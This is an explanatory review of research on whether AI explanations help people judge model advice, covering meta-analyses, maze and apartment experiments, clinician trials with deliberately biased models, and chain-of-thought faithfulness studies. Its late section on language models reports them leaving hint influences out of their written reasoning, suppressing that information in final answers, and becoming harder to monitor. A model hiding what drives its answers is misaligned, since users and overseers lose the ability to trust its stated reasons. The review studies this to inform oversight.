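Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust. They call this moderate in their abstract, but it is weak on the paper's own scale, where moderate correlations start at 0.3. Explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. If both quantities follow a bell curve, about 56 of every 100 people who get above-average explainability also have above-average trust, compared with 50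 if the two were unrelated.

The studies' results also varied widely, and differences between the studies, rather than chance, accounted for about 78% of the variation. Explanations may therefore matter much more to trust in some settings than the average suggests, and not at all in others. A correlation also doesn't show the direction of influence, since people who already trust a system may find it easier to understand.

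The best summary of research on decisions is *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026). It combines 27 articles on classification tasks, in which people choose between set answers, so it excludes experiments on prices. Its comparison of AI advice with and without explanations covers 7,706 participants and found that explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations.

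A standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary. Suppose people with AI advice alone get 75% of cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so about two-thirds of them score between 65% and 85%. An improvement of 0.09 standard deviations would raise the average to 75.9%, or about one more right answer in every 110 cases. By contrast, people who had both advice and explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, which is about 5 percentage points on the same assumption. Most of that gain probably comes from the advice.

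Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag graded the studies by their risk of bias, which could arise, for example, if researchers dropped participants after assigning them to groups or did not report how they had assigned them. The average effect was 0.28 in the studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those at low risk. The low-risk average is not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with anything from slight harm (−0.04) to a small benefit (0.14).

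The average effect doesn't seem to be near zero mainly because large benefits in some studies cancel out large harms in others. Removing the five most extreme of the 68 comparisons eliminated most of the variation between studies and left the effect at 0.10. The kind of explanation made no significant difference, whether it gave the weight of each feature, similar cases or the changes that would have altered the result.

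The harm in the apartment experiments is larger than these averages. The published test results imply that seeing the weights reduced people's correction of the three-bathroom price by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second and fourth. But the researchers chose these cases because the model got them badly wrong. In a test of mostly ordinary cases, the average could easily hide an effect like this, which would still matter if the rare cases were the dangerous ones.

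### More trust and no more right answers

One of these meta-analyses links explanations to greater trust, and the other finds almost no improvement in decisions. Both findings can hold, because trust can lead people to follow bad advice as well as good. Suppose a model advises on 100 cases with two possible answers and gets 80 right.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice (out of 80) | 66 | 70 |
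| Follows wrong advice (out of 20) | 12 | 16 |
| Follows advice in total | 78 | 86 |
| Decides correctly | 74 | 74 |

With explanations, this person trusts the model more and follows it in eight more cases, but gets no more cases right overall. The model is right in four of those eight cases and wrong in the other four, so the extra correct decisions and extra mistakes cancel out.

Better decisions don't prove understanding either. Someone who followed all the advice without thinking would get 80 cases right and beat both results in the table. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, point out that when an AI system is more accurate than people, explanations may improve results merely by encouraging blind trust. This could account for some of the small average benefit that Haag found.

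Explanations can affect how well people feel they understand a system without affecting their trust in it. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate six job applicants using their CVs and a program's suitability scores. Three of the scores were accurate and three were far too low. Half the participants also saw a chart of how work experience, grades, language skills and other features had affected each score.

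The charts raised people's sense of understanding from 2.6 to 3.0 on a five-point scale but did not noticeably change their trust. They made little difference to people's ratings when the scores were accurate, but when the scores were too low, people with charts stayed closer to those scores. This last comparison was exploratory rather than the planned main test, but it resembles the apartment result. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites similar failures among hospital clinicians and users of language models.

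### When an explanation is cheap to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues reply that overreliance isn't inevitable. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of being right, and that many experiments have used explanations that don't make checking easier. In one earlier experiment, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation for the program's answer was a list of the calories in each ingredient. Checking that list is about as hard as estimating the meal's calories.

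The researchers tested this with mazes in which people had to find the one real exit among four. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, roughly as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw its route highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. In the first study, 340 people solved either small and medium mazes (10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares) or large ones (50 by 50).

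As the researchers had expected, the highlighted route did not reduce overreliance in the small mazes, because people could easily find the exit themselves. In the large mazes, it reduced overreliance and helped people choose the right exit more often. A large maze is hard to solve, but checking whether a coloured line crosses a wall is much easier. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in the medium mazes but did not find one.

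Their other studies varied effort and reward directly. Overreliance fell when explanations were easier to check, such as a route drawn as a coloured line rather than written out as "left, up, right". It also fell when people earned more for correct answers. Participants in the apartment experiments were paid a flat fee, so they had little reason to make an effort.

This is good evidence that explanations can help people catch errors, but a maze is an unusually favourable case. A route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, so checking the explanation also checks the answer. The apartment formula shows only that the model would produce this price. To judge whether the price is reasonable, a user has to know what a third bathroom is worth in a one-bedroom apartment, and the formula can't help with that. Every wrong answer in the mazes also came with a visibly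 broken route, but a real model can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer.

The results for the job applicants are harder to explain this way. Checking the charts seems to have been fairly easy, because the CV was on the same page. One chart showed English skills as a point against an applicant whose CV described her as fluent. Yet people with charts corrected the low scores less than people without them. So explanations may have to be easy to check to reduce overreliance, but that isn't always enough, because people also have to decide to check.

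### Making people think first

Designers can push people to think before they decide. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested what psychologists call cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick decision, for example by making the person wait before seeing the explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary of the results, forcing reduced overreliance on wrong advice, but it also made people follow right advice less often, which offset some of the gain. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Halverson found a similar gap between preference and performance with rules and tables.

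The third apartment experiment indirectly supports forcing. When people had to price every apartment before they saw the model, the disadvantage of seeing the weights disappeared. They had already looked at the odd apartments and had a price of their own to defend. This evidence is only suggestive, because it compares separate experiments that also differed in other ways, such as the amount of practice. Even here, people who could see the weights did no better at correcting the model than people who couldn't.

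Afroogh and colleagues propose having experts test and certify the outputs of black-box models instead of trying to explain the models to users. They compare this with acetaminophen, a painkiller that doctors have used safely for decades without fully understanding how it works. Their criticism covers post-hoc explanations but not interpretable models such as the apartment formula. A user can't learn from certification, or from a good track record, whether the case in front of her is an exception.

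The red message in the fourth experiment helped with that. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases and warn users, and hiding the first model's weights until they ask for them. The warning would not have to explain how the first model works. But it would miss cases like the asthma patients, who were too common in the hospital records to look unusual.

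## A trial of explanations with hospital clinicians

Experts may catch errors that lay people miss. Researchers at the University of Michigan, including Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding and Jenna Wiens, tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states and published the results in the medical journal JAMA in December 2023. Most of the harm from a bad model remained even when clinicians could see its reasoning. US regulators had asked developers to make a model's logic open to review, partly in the hope that clinicians would spot bad reasoning.

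### Models built to be wrong about some patients

The participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each worked online through nine vignettes, short descriptions of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinician then judged how likely each of three diseases was to be a cause: pneumonia, heart failure, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. Clinicians assessed each disease separately because a patient can have more than one.

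The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, describes the order. The first two vignettes came without AI, the next six with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague. Three of the six AI vignettes used a standard model and three used a model with a deliberate bias. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, the trial's registry entry, lists the biases, of which each participant met one:

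- The model always rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over.
- The model always rated heart failure as likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more.
- The model always rated COPD as likely if the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray.

The predictions for the other two diseases still came from the standard model. For each bias, one group saw explanations and another did not, making six groups. Altogether, 226 clinicians saw explanations and 231 saw only predictions.

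Real models can develop similar faults. Wiens gives the example of a model trained on records in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. The model could learn that being female lowers the risk. The filter resembles another known shortcut, in which a model learns how a hospital produces its images and uses that as a sign of disease.

The explanations were heat maps, coloured overlays that mark the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the prediction. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reproduces two of them. One, from the standard model, has a bright patch over a lung of a patient with pneumonia. The other, from the age-biased model, colours the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae. The researchers had trained that model to estimate age, which shows in bone density, and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia.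 Its map therefore explained the output fairly faithfully, even though the model was a bad way to predict pneumonia.

### A small gain and a larger loss

Without AI, the clinicians got 73.0% of their assessments right, with a 95% confidence interval of 68.3% to 77.8%. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Predictions shown | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
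|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Heat maps reduced this loss by 2.3 points, but the interval for the reduction runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have made the loss slightly worse or prevented more than half of it, though still well short of all of it.

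Most of the loss was in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. All three biases produced false alarms, so clinicians who followed these models would be expected to lose specificity. For example, an 80-year-old with heart failure might get antibiotics for pneumonia she didn't have.

With the standard model, clinicians who saw heat maps gained slightly more, but the intervals overlap so much that this is weak evidence that the maps helped. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant.

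### Why coloured bones did not warn anyone

Jabbour told an interviewer that the team had thought the maps made the models' bias obvious, because they coloured only areas unrelated to the disease. The researchers expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the predictions.

Many participants, however, did not know that a model can be systematically wrong about a whole group of patients. Without that knowledge, they had little reason to treat a bright collarbone as a warning. They could take it for a quirk of the software or suppose the model had found something there. The prediction was also believable, since old people often get pneumonia.

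Heat maps also leave out most of what a clinician would need to know. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues) points out that they show where a model focused but not what it focused on. Colour on a collarbone could mean that the model was responding to the density of the bone, a fracture or the edge of the image. To conclude that the model was estimating age, the clinician had to know that bones reveal age and suspect that the model had learned the wrong task. The filter was probably even harder to detect, because it isn't in any particular place in the image.

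The arithmetic behind one common type, the class activation map, makes the limitation clearer. The last layers of an image network produce a set of coarse grids, each of which records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the X-ray. Call the strength of pattern k at a given place Aₖ(x, y), and its weight for pneumonia wₖ. In networks that average each grid before adding them up, the map M and the model's score for pneumonia are:

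M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(x, y)

score = average of M over the whole image + a constant

The map is the score spread out over the image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, conclude that it is therefore not independent evidence about the decision. In the formula, each point on the map is a sum over all the patterns, so a reader can't tell which patterns made the collarbone bright, and even if they could, the patterns have no names.

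Some features of the trial may have made the maps look less useful than they could be. The participants had no training in reading them and were young, with a median age of 34. They were clinicians who treat such patients, and radiologists might have got more information from the maps. An online survey puts no patient at risk, so some participants may have taken less care than they would on a ward. The trial also tested only one kind of explanation, so it doesn't show that clinicians would miss the same fault if the explanation were a sentence stating that the model was using the patient's age.

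### Ordinary errors may leave nothing to see

In the Michigan trial, the maps at least contained a clue to the model's errors. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether this also holds for errors that nobody planted. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them on 25,554 X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were wrong, depending on the network and the site.

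For each map, the researchers divided the share of the colour on the chest by the chest's share of the image. If 80% of the colour falls on a chest that fills half the image, the result is 1.6. For one of the networks, typical values were between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, whether the finding was right or wrong.

The model's confidence, measured by how far its score was above the cut-off, was a better guide. In Hanoi, 56.6% of this network's reported findings were wrong. Keeping the more confident half reduced that to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it only to 50.3%. At the hospital where the network was trained, selecting by the maps slightly increased the error rate.

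This measure is crude because the spine lies between the lungs, so colour on the vertebrae would probably count as well placed. An attentive radiologist would judge placement better. But the maps also failed a stricter test on a set of Stanford X-rays. With the better network, the brightest point fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined for 57.5% of findings. Radiologists who marked the spot themselves achieved 88.8%. If maps are misplaced this often, a clinician who distrusted every prediction with a misplaced map would reject many correct ones.

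### Judging the model instead of the patient

Doctors can be quick to reject a misplaced heat map when asked about the model. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) showed X-rays of pneumonia or a collapsed lung to 22 doctors and 22 computer science students. Each X-ray came with a heat map and a score from 0 to 1 for how faithfully the map described the model. The researchers had invented the models, maps and scores, and told all participants that each model was 97% accurate. Participants rated each model from −2 (reject) to +2 (recommend).

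Among doctors who had diagnosed all the X-rays correctly, a map on the correct part of the lung raised the rating by 1.8 points when the faithfulness score was high, and by 1.1 points when the score was close to zero, meaning that the map hardly described the model. The score made no statistically significant difference. One doctor said that seeing the heat map mattered more than "any F value stats".

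Expertise seems to be the cause. After Han and colleagues taught the students to tell male from female monarch butterflies, the students judged butterfly models in the same way. The paper also concludes that lay people judge by faithfulness, but the evidence for this is weak, because neither the map's position nor its faithfulness score significantly changed the students' ratings in the X-ray test.

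These doctors gave lower ratings to models whose maps were in the wrong place, whereas the Michigan clinicians followed such models. A likely reason is that Han and colleagues explained how to read the maps and then asked the doctors to judge the model, while the Michigan clinicians had a patient to diagnose. The red warning in the apartment experiment also helped by drawing people's attention to the oddity. But a doctor who judges a model by the position of its map will approve a biased one whenever the colour falls on the lung.

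Clinicians in interviews openly describe the same habit. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a senior doctor in neonatal care preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth". This preference can screen out discoveries along with errors, as can the monotonicity constraints that Freitas recommends. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, several users complained that the factors in the explanations were not physiologically plausible, and the explanations did not significantly increase how closely users followed the advice.

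### Taking part of the advice

Researchers can usually establish afterwards whether a diagnosis was right, but this is often harder for a treatment decision, and a doctor can also accept only part of a recommendation. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 24 intensive-care clinicians who thought aloud while making decisions about four patients with sepsis. The clinicians consulted a model that sorts patients' conditions into 750 states. For each state, it recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), based on how patients in past records fared.

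The researchers chose moments when the model disagreed with what most doctors had done. Clinicians who had not seen its advice happened to make the recommended choice 33% of the time, compared with about 42% for those who had seen it, with or without an explanation. But adding a chart of the most influential factors raised clinicians' ratings of the model's usefulness by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, and their ratings of its effect on their confidence by 1.1 points. Clinicians always saw the plain recommendation before the explained ones, so growing familiarity may account for some of the increase.

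The recordings show why the rate of agreement hardly changed. Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout. Some accepted or overrode each recommendation as a whole, and others used at least part of every recommendation. The rest weighed the parts of a recommendation separately, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. A clinician might start the vasopressor, refuse the fluids and plan to reassess in a few hours.

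A simple count of followed and rejected advice misses this. It would record the negotiator as disagreeing with the model even though the advice had changed the treatment. It would also miss the effect on one clinician who kept to the original plan but said the recommendation had prompted more thought about vasopressors. Both responses are closer to taking an informed part in a decision than to accepting or refusing a score. Nobody knows whether this is better for patients, because the right treatment for these four is unknown, and following half of a recommendation may work worse than following all or none of it.

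### Explanations in a doctor's own terms

Since the Michigan trial, researchers have tested explanations other than heat maps, with some success. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues gave 76 dermatologists a program that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each explanation names a visual feature that dermatologists use and marks where it is. The dermatologists' accuracy, averaged over melanomas and moles, was 79.9% with the program's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with explanations, a statistically significant difference.

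The gain is also small, at less than half an image per person, with each dermatologist seeing 16 images. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Everyone saw the images first without explanations and later with them, so a second look may have helped, although Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors remember such images poorly. The program also produces the diagnosis and the named features as separate outputs, so a feature can be medically sensible without having led to the diagnosis.

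Clinicians prefer explanations of this kind. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) found that they accepted advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with the result alone or with a SHAP chart. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), 33 physicians and medical students rated eight kinds of explanation for X-ray diagnoses. A box around the suspicious area together with a written report scored 4.2 out of 5 for understandability. Heat maps scored 2.7, which was lower than the 3.2 for giving no explanation.

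Across all kinds of explanation, half the participants still trusted false AI diagnoses. Wrong diagnoses were most common with heat maps, but even with the favourite kind of explanation, 32% were wrong. Wagner and Schlippe showed only one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis for each kind, so the differences between kinds may partly reflect how hard the X-rays were.

Figures for trust in wrong advice can also exaggerate overreliance, because doctors make some of the same mistakes unaided. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from 2026, allowed for this by also running the program in consultations where doctors couldn't see its suggestions. When the program was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations, compared with 19 of 47 for doctors who didn't see it. The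 difference could be due to chance, and most of the mistakes that look like overreliance might have happened anyway.

More elaborate explanations don't reliably help either. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their program explained its estimate by comparing parts of the image with parts of earlier images, much as a clinician might say that an image looks like a 30-week fetus. The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 when they saw the program's estimate, and 14.3 when they also saw its explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not significant, and the program's own average error was 9.4 days.

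The ten clinicians varied widely around these averages. One agreed with the program on 49% of images without explanations and 98% with them, while another went from 97% to 69%. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Clinicians who did better with explanations tended to call them helpful afterwards, so opinion roughly matched performance, unlike in several experiments with lay people. However, the trial included only ten clinicians, and they were not used to estimating age by eye.

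Explanations can also put clinicians off. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), radiologists complained that heat maps for a muscle disease were "very broad and generic". Five of the seven clinicians fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, cites one in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Heart specialists interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* wanted several kinds of explanation in layers. The study also calls training for users crucial, and the Michigan trial offered no training.

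### Hiding the predictions that are wrong

If clinicians can't pick out bad predictions, a program could hide those predictions from them, and the Michigan team tried this next. For *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 259 clinicians in nine states to treat patients with the same three diseases. Each clinician handled three cases alone and six with a model. For half of them, the model withheld its wrong predictions and displayed a message that it "defers to you". It still showed its predictions for the patient's other possible diseases.

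The results below concern only the diseases for which the program had marked its prediction as potentially harmful.

| | Treatment decisions correct | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Wrong predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong advice did about as much harm as in the 2023 study, although the two studies measured harm differently. Withholding the wrong advice brought unneeded treatment back to normal, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than normal, which may be the worse error in respiratory failure. They seem to have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, even though all of them had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean that. The predictions that were shown may instead have drawn their attention away from the missing one.

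When the model withheld its wrong predictions, clinicians who had used decision-support software before returned to their normal accuracy, while those new to such software regained only 3 of the 12 points they had lost. Experience may teach people what a withheld prediction means. However, the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to separate the effects of experience, age and profession.

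The experiment made the method look better than it would in practice, because the researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. The program therefore withheld every wrong prediction and only a few correct ones. A hospital doesn't have the true diagnosis when it needs the advice, so it would have to rely on something like the model's confidence. In Hanoi, 42% of even the more confident findings were wrong.

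## Language models that write out their reasons

In the Michigan trial, a heat map could colour a patient's collarbone but could not show the doctor that the model was estimating age. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can write such an explanation in ordinary English. If a doctor asks why it suggests pneumonia, it will mention the fever, the cough and the shadow on the X-ray, and then answer her follow-up questions. Language models can already give reasons that people can read, but comprehensible decisions require more than that.

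MYCIN's replies to WHY were also in English, but the program took them from its record of the rules it had just applied. A language model keeps no such record. It produces text in short pieces, and computes each piece by running all the text so far through a network with billions of weights. It produces its reasons the same way, and nothing guarantees that they describe how the network arrived at the answer.

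If a language model writes the diagnosis "pneumonia" before its reasons, those reasons can't have caused the diagnosis. They are a likely continuation of text that already contains it. Many models now write out their working, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. This working can affect the answer because the model computes each new piece of text from everything before it. But the earlier text also includes the question, and something in the question can sway the answer without appearing in the working.

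Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without being faithful. Finding out whether it is faithful requires an experiment.

### Hints that changed the answer

One kind of experiment tries to influence a model's answer, then checks whether the influence appears in its written reasoning. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered every question first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. If the wrong answer was C, for example, the hint might be that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C, that the model itself had chosen C in an earlier conversation, or that C came from an answer key somebody had accessed without permission. If the model switched to C, Young counted the hint as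 the cause. A separate language model then judged whether the written reasoning openly relied on the hint.

The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about a third of all attempts with a written hint. The working acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of these, or 69.7%. In the rest, a reader of the full working would have found an argument for a wrong answer and no sign that a hint had prompted it. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and had little to do with their size.

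How often the working acknowledged the hint also depended on the type of hint. It acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, the professor's opinion in 53.9% and the supposed earlier answer in 35.5%. This is a problem for medicine, because doctors often mention what they already suspect. A doctor who writes "I think this is pneumonia, do you agree?" has given the model a hint much like the professor's opinion, which the working acknowledged less often than the answer key.

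The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. A second way of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6%. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found a rate of 74.8%, while an earlier test by Chen and colleagues found 39%, perhaps partly because Young's hints were more explicit. Adding almost any text to a question can also change a model's answer, so some switches may have had nothing to do with what the hint said.

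People who use these models may see only the final answer, and so not learn about a hint that the model mentioned in its working. Young searched the workings and the final answers for keywords related to the hint, such as "professor", and found them in about 87.5% of the workings but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. But they may leave it out simply because the prompt asked them to select one option, which doesn't call for a full account.

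*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that working can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This seems right. The professor's opinion might lead the model to write an argument for C, and that argument might then produce the answer, so the working would be true but incomplete. The paper also points out that a mention proves little, since the model may only be comparing the hint with an answer it has already reached. But if the working leaves out the hint's influence, it leaves out what a doctor would most want to know, which is whether the model is giving her a second opinion or merely repeating her suspicion.

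Researchers can also test whether a model's answer depends on the steps it writes out, using a method described in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026). They replace the network's internal values at the words of one step with values from a version in which that step has a different result. If the final answer changes to match, it depended on that step. In a comparison of two models, the more capable model's answers depended on its written steps more reliably. As the tasks got harder, the weaker model still wrote out steps, but they stopped determining its answers.

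Two models are too few to establish a trend, and better models may also write down less of their reasoning, which would leave fewer steps to check in the chain of thought. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Moles, rashes and fluent reasons

Unfaithful reasons could still help people if they drew attention to the right facts. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested written reasons on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Each lay person judged whether the moles in 12 photographs were melanomas or harmless. An image classifier also gave a diagnosis for each photograph, and it was right for ten and wrong for two.

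Everyone saw the classifier's diagnosis and its confidence. Some saw nothing else, and others also saw a heat map, similar images or written reasons. GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote the reasons but played no part in the diagnosis, so its account could match the classifier's actual basis for the diagnosis only by chance.

The table gives the change in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with their diagnoses without AI.

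| Shown with the diagnosis | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written reasons made people follow the classifier more, whether it was right or wrong. They produced the largest overall gain in accuracy only because the classifier was usually right. Compared with the bare diagnosis, they raised people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the classifier was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same at other levels of classifier accuracy, written reasons would raise people's average accuracy whenever the classifier was right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5)). A developer who looked only at the average would therefore adopt them, even though they make the classifier's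 mistakes more harmful.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays, but when the classifier was wrong, the extra harm from written reasons was statistically significant. Poor reasons could also persuade people. Three dermatologists graded the explanations, and when the diagnosis was right, lay people gained more from poor written reasons than from poor heat maps or poorly matched images. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

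In one of the misleading cases, the classifier had called a harmless but irregular mole a melanoma. The written reasons included "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, and an irregular mole may well show some. A careful lay person could have compared that sentence with the photograph, found it roughly true and become more confident in the wrong diagnosis. To judge how strongly the asymmetry pointed to melanoma, she would also have needed to know how often harmless moles are asymmetrical.

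The physicians had a harder task, which was to name the skin disease in each photograph without a list of options. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. The classifier's suggestions raised this by 21.5 percentage points. When the suggestions were wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whether or not the suggestions came with written reasons. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them.

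That is plausible, but this result is weak evidence for it. The physicians started at 11.5% accuracy, so they had very few correct answers that bad advice could change, whereas the lay people started at 69.7%. To allow for the difference in difficulty, the researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. More of the students were what the paper calls deferential, meaning they were right only when the AI was right. But a student who ignored the AI and knew little about skin disease could easily have shown the same pattern. The study clearly shows that written reasons can mislead lay people, but it is less certain how well physicians resist them.

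Physicians' accuracy also rose less with written reasons (17.7 points) than with the bare diagnosis (about 26 points), though this difference could be due to chance. Written reasons did bring their confidence more into line with their accuracy. Among physicians who got written reasons, the share who were fully deferential was 19 points higher when they saw the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis than when they saw it afterward.

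### Does visible reasoning invite deference?

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, offer an explanation of why people might defer to a program that writes out its reasoning. Phrases such as "on reflection, I revise that assumption" sound like a person thinking aloud, so readers treat the program as something that can think. They defer only if they also believe that the program knows better than they do, since people would not ask just anyone who can think to calculate a drug dose. They may then assume that a program that is good at one task is good at others.

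Lack and colleagues make a conceptual argument and report no experiment of their own. They state that a chain of thought does not necessarily increase deference. The dermatology results fit their account, but they also fit a simpler one, in which a sentence takes less effort to understand than a heat map or a row of images of similar moles. Researchers could test which account is right by giving people the same reasons in an impersonal style and in one that sounds like thinking aloud.

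Lack and colleagues recommend discouraging people from asking models for reasons. This would remove some false reassurance, but also some useful pointers, because a reason sometimes includes a fact that the reader can look up.

### Three physicians and a model that uses tools

Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, studied a model that provides such pointers. An agentic model can use tools while it works, such as searching medical guidelines or calculating a clinical score, and the user can see the results. The researchers compared OpenAI's o3 with its tools, the same model without them, and the older GPT-4o, which gave answers without reasoning. Three physicians assessed the models' responses to 315 cases from medical exams, textbooks and similar sources, without being told which model had written each response.

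One case involved a 24-year-old woman with a racing heart and poorly controlled asthma. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine, the standard first treatment. With tools, it first recommended adenosine again, then searched for whether the drug was safe for people with asthma, found a guideline warning that adenosine could dangerously narrow her airways, and switched to verapamil. A physician could follow these steps and read the guideline herself.

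The physicians preferred the tool-using model's reasoning in 265 of the 315 cases, and in 119 of these mainly because it cited literature or guidelines. They also ranked the three models' final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. Yan and colleagues counted a wrong answer ranked first as overreliance, and a right answer ranked second or third as unjustified distrust. The totals below are calculated from the published percentages and may be off by one.

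| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers ranked first | 49 of 205 (23.9%) | 67 of 245 (27.4%) |
| Right answers not ranked first | 5 of 110 (4.6%) | 37 of 70 (52.9%) |

On these figures, the physicians' trust was better calibrated when the model had tools. Total errors fell from 104 to 54, a statistically significant difference, and about two-thirds of that drop comes from the second row. Overreliance fell by 18 cases, mostly because the model with tools gave 40 fewer wrong answers. The difference between the two rates of overreliance is small enough to be due to chance.

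The ranking also makes both kinds of error hard to interpret. Physicians had to rank one answer first in every case, so when all three were wrong, they were counted as overreliant whatever they chose. When two were right, they had to rank one of them lower, and it was counted as distrusted. This could explain many of the 37, because the tool-using model was right more often and would have ranked first in many cases that both versions got right. The 24% therefore doesn't mean that physicians would have acted on a quarter of the wrong answers. A better test would let them reject all three.

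The study also does not show that visible steps caused the extra trust. The model got 110 answers right with tools and 70 without, so physicians may simply have recognised better answers. Even with tools, it was wrong in almost two-thirds of the cases. Another language model marked the answers, which adds some uncertainty. Yan and colleagues chose o3, already an older model, because newer ones hid the individual steps from users.

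### Evidence within reach

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied what people do when they can open the documents behind an answer. Each of 208 lay participants saw eight claims, with a language model's verdict on whether each was true. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to open two documents the model had used, shown on the same screen. They then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research.

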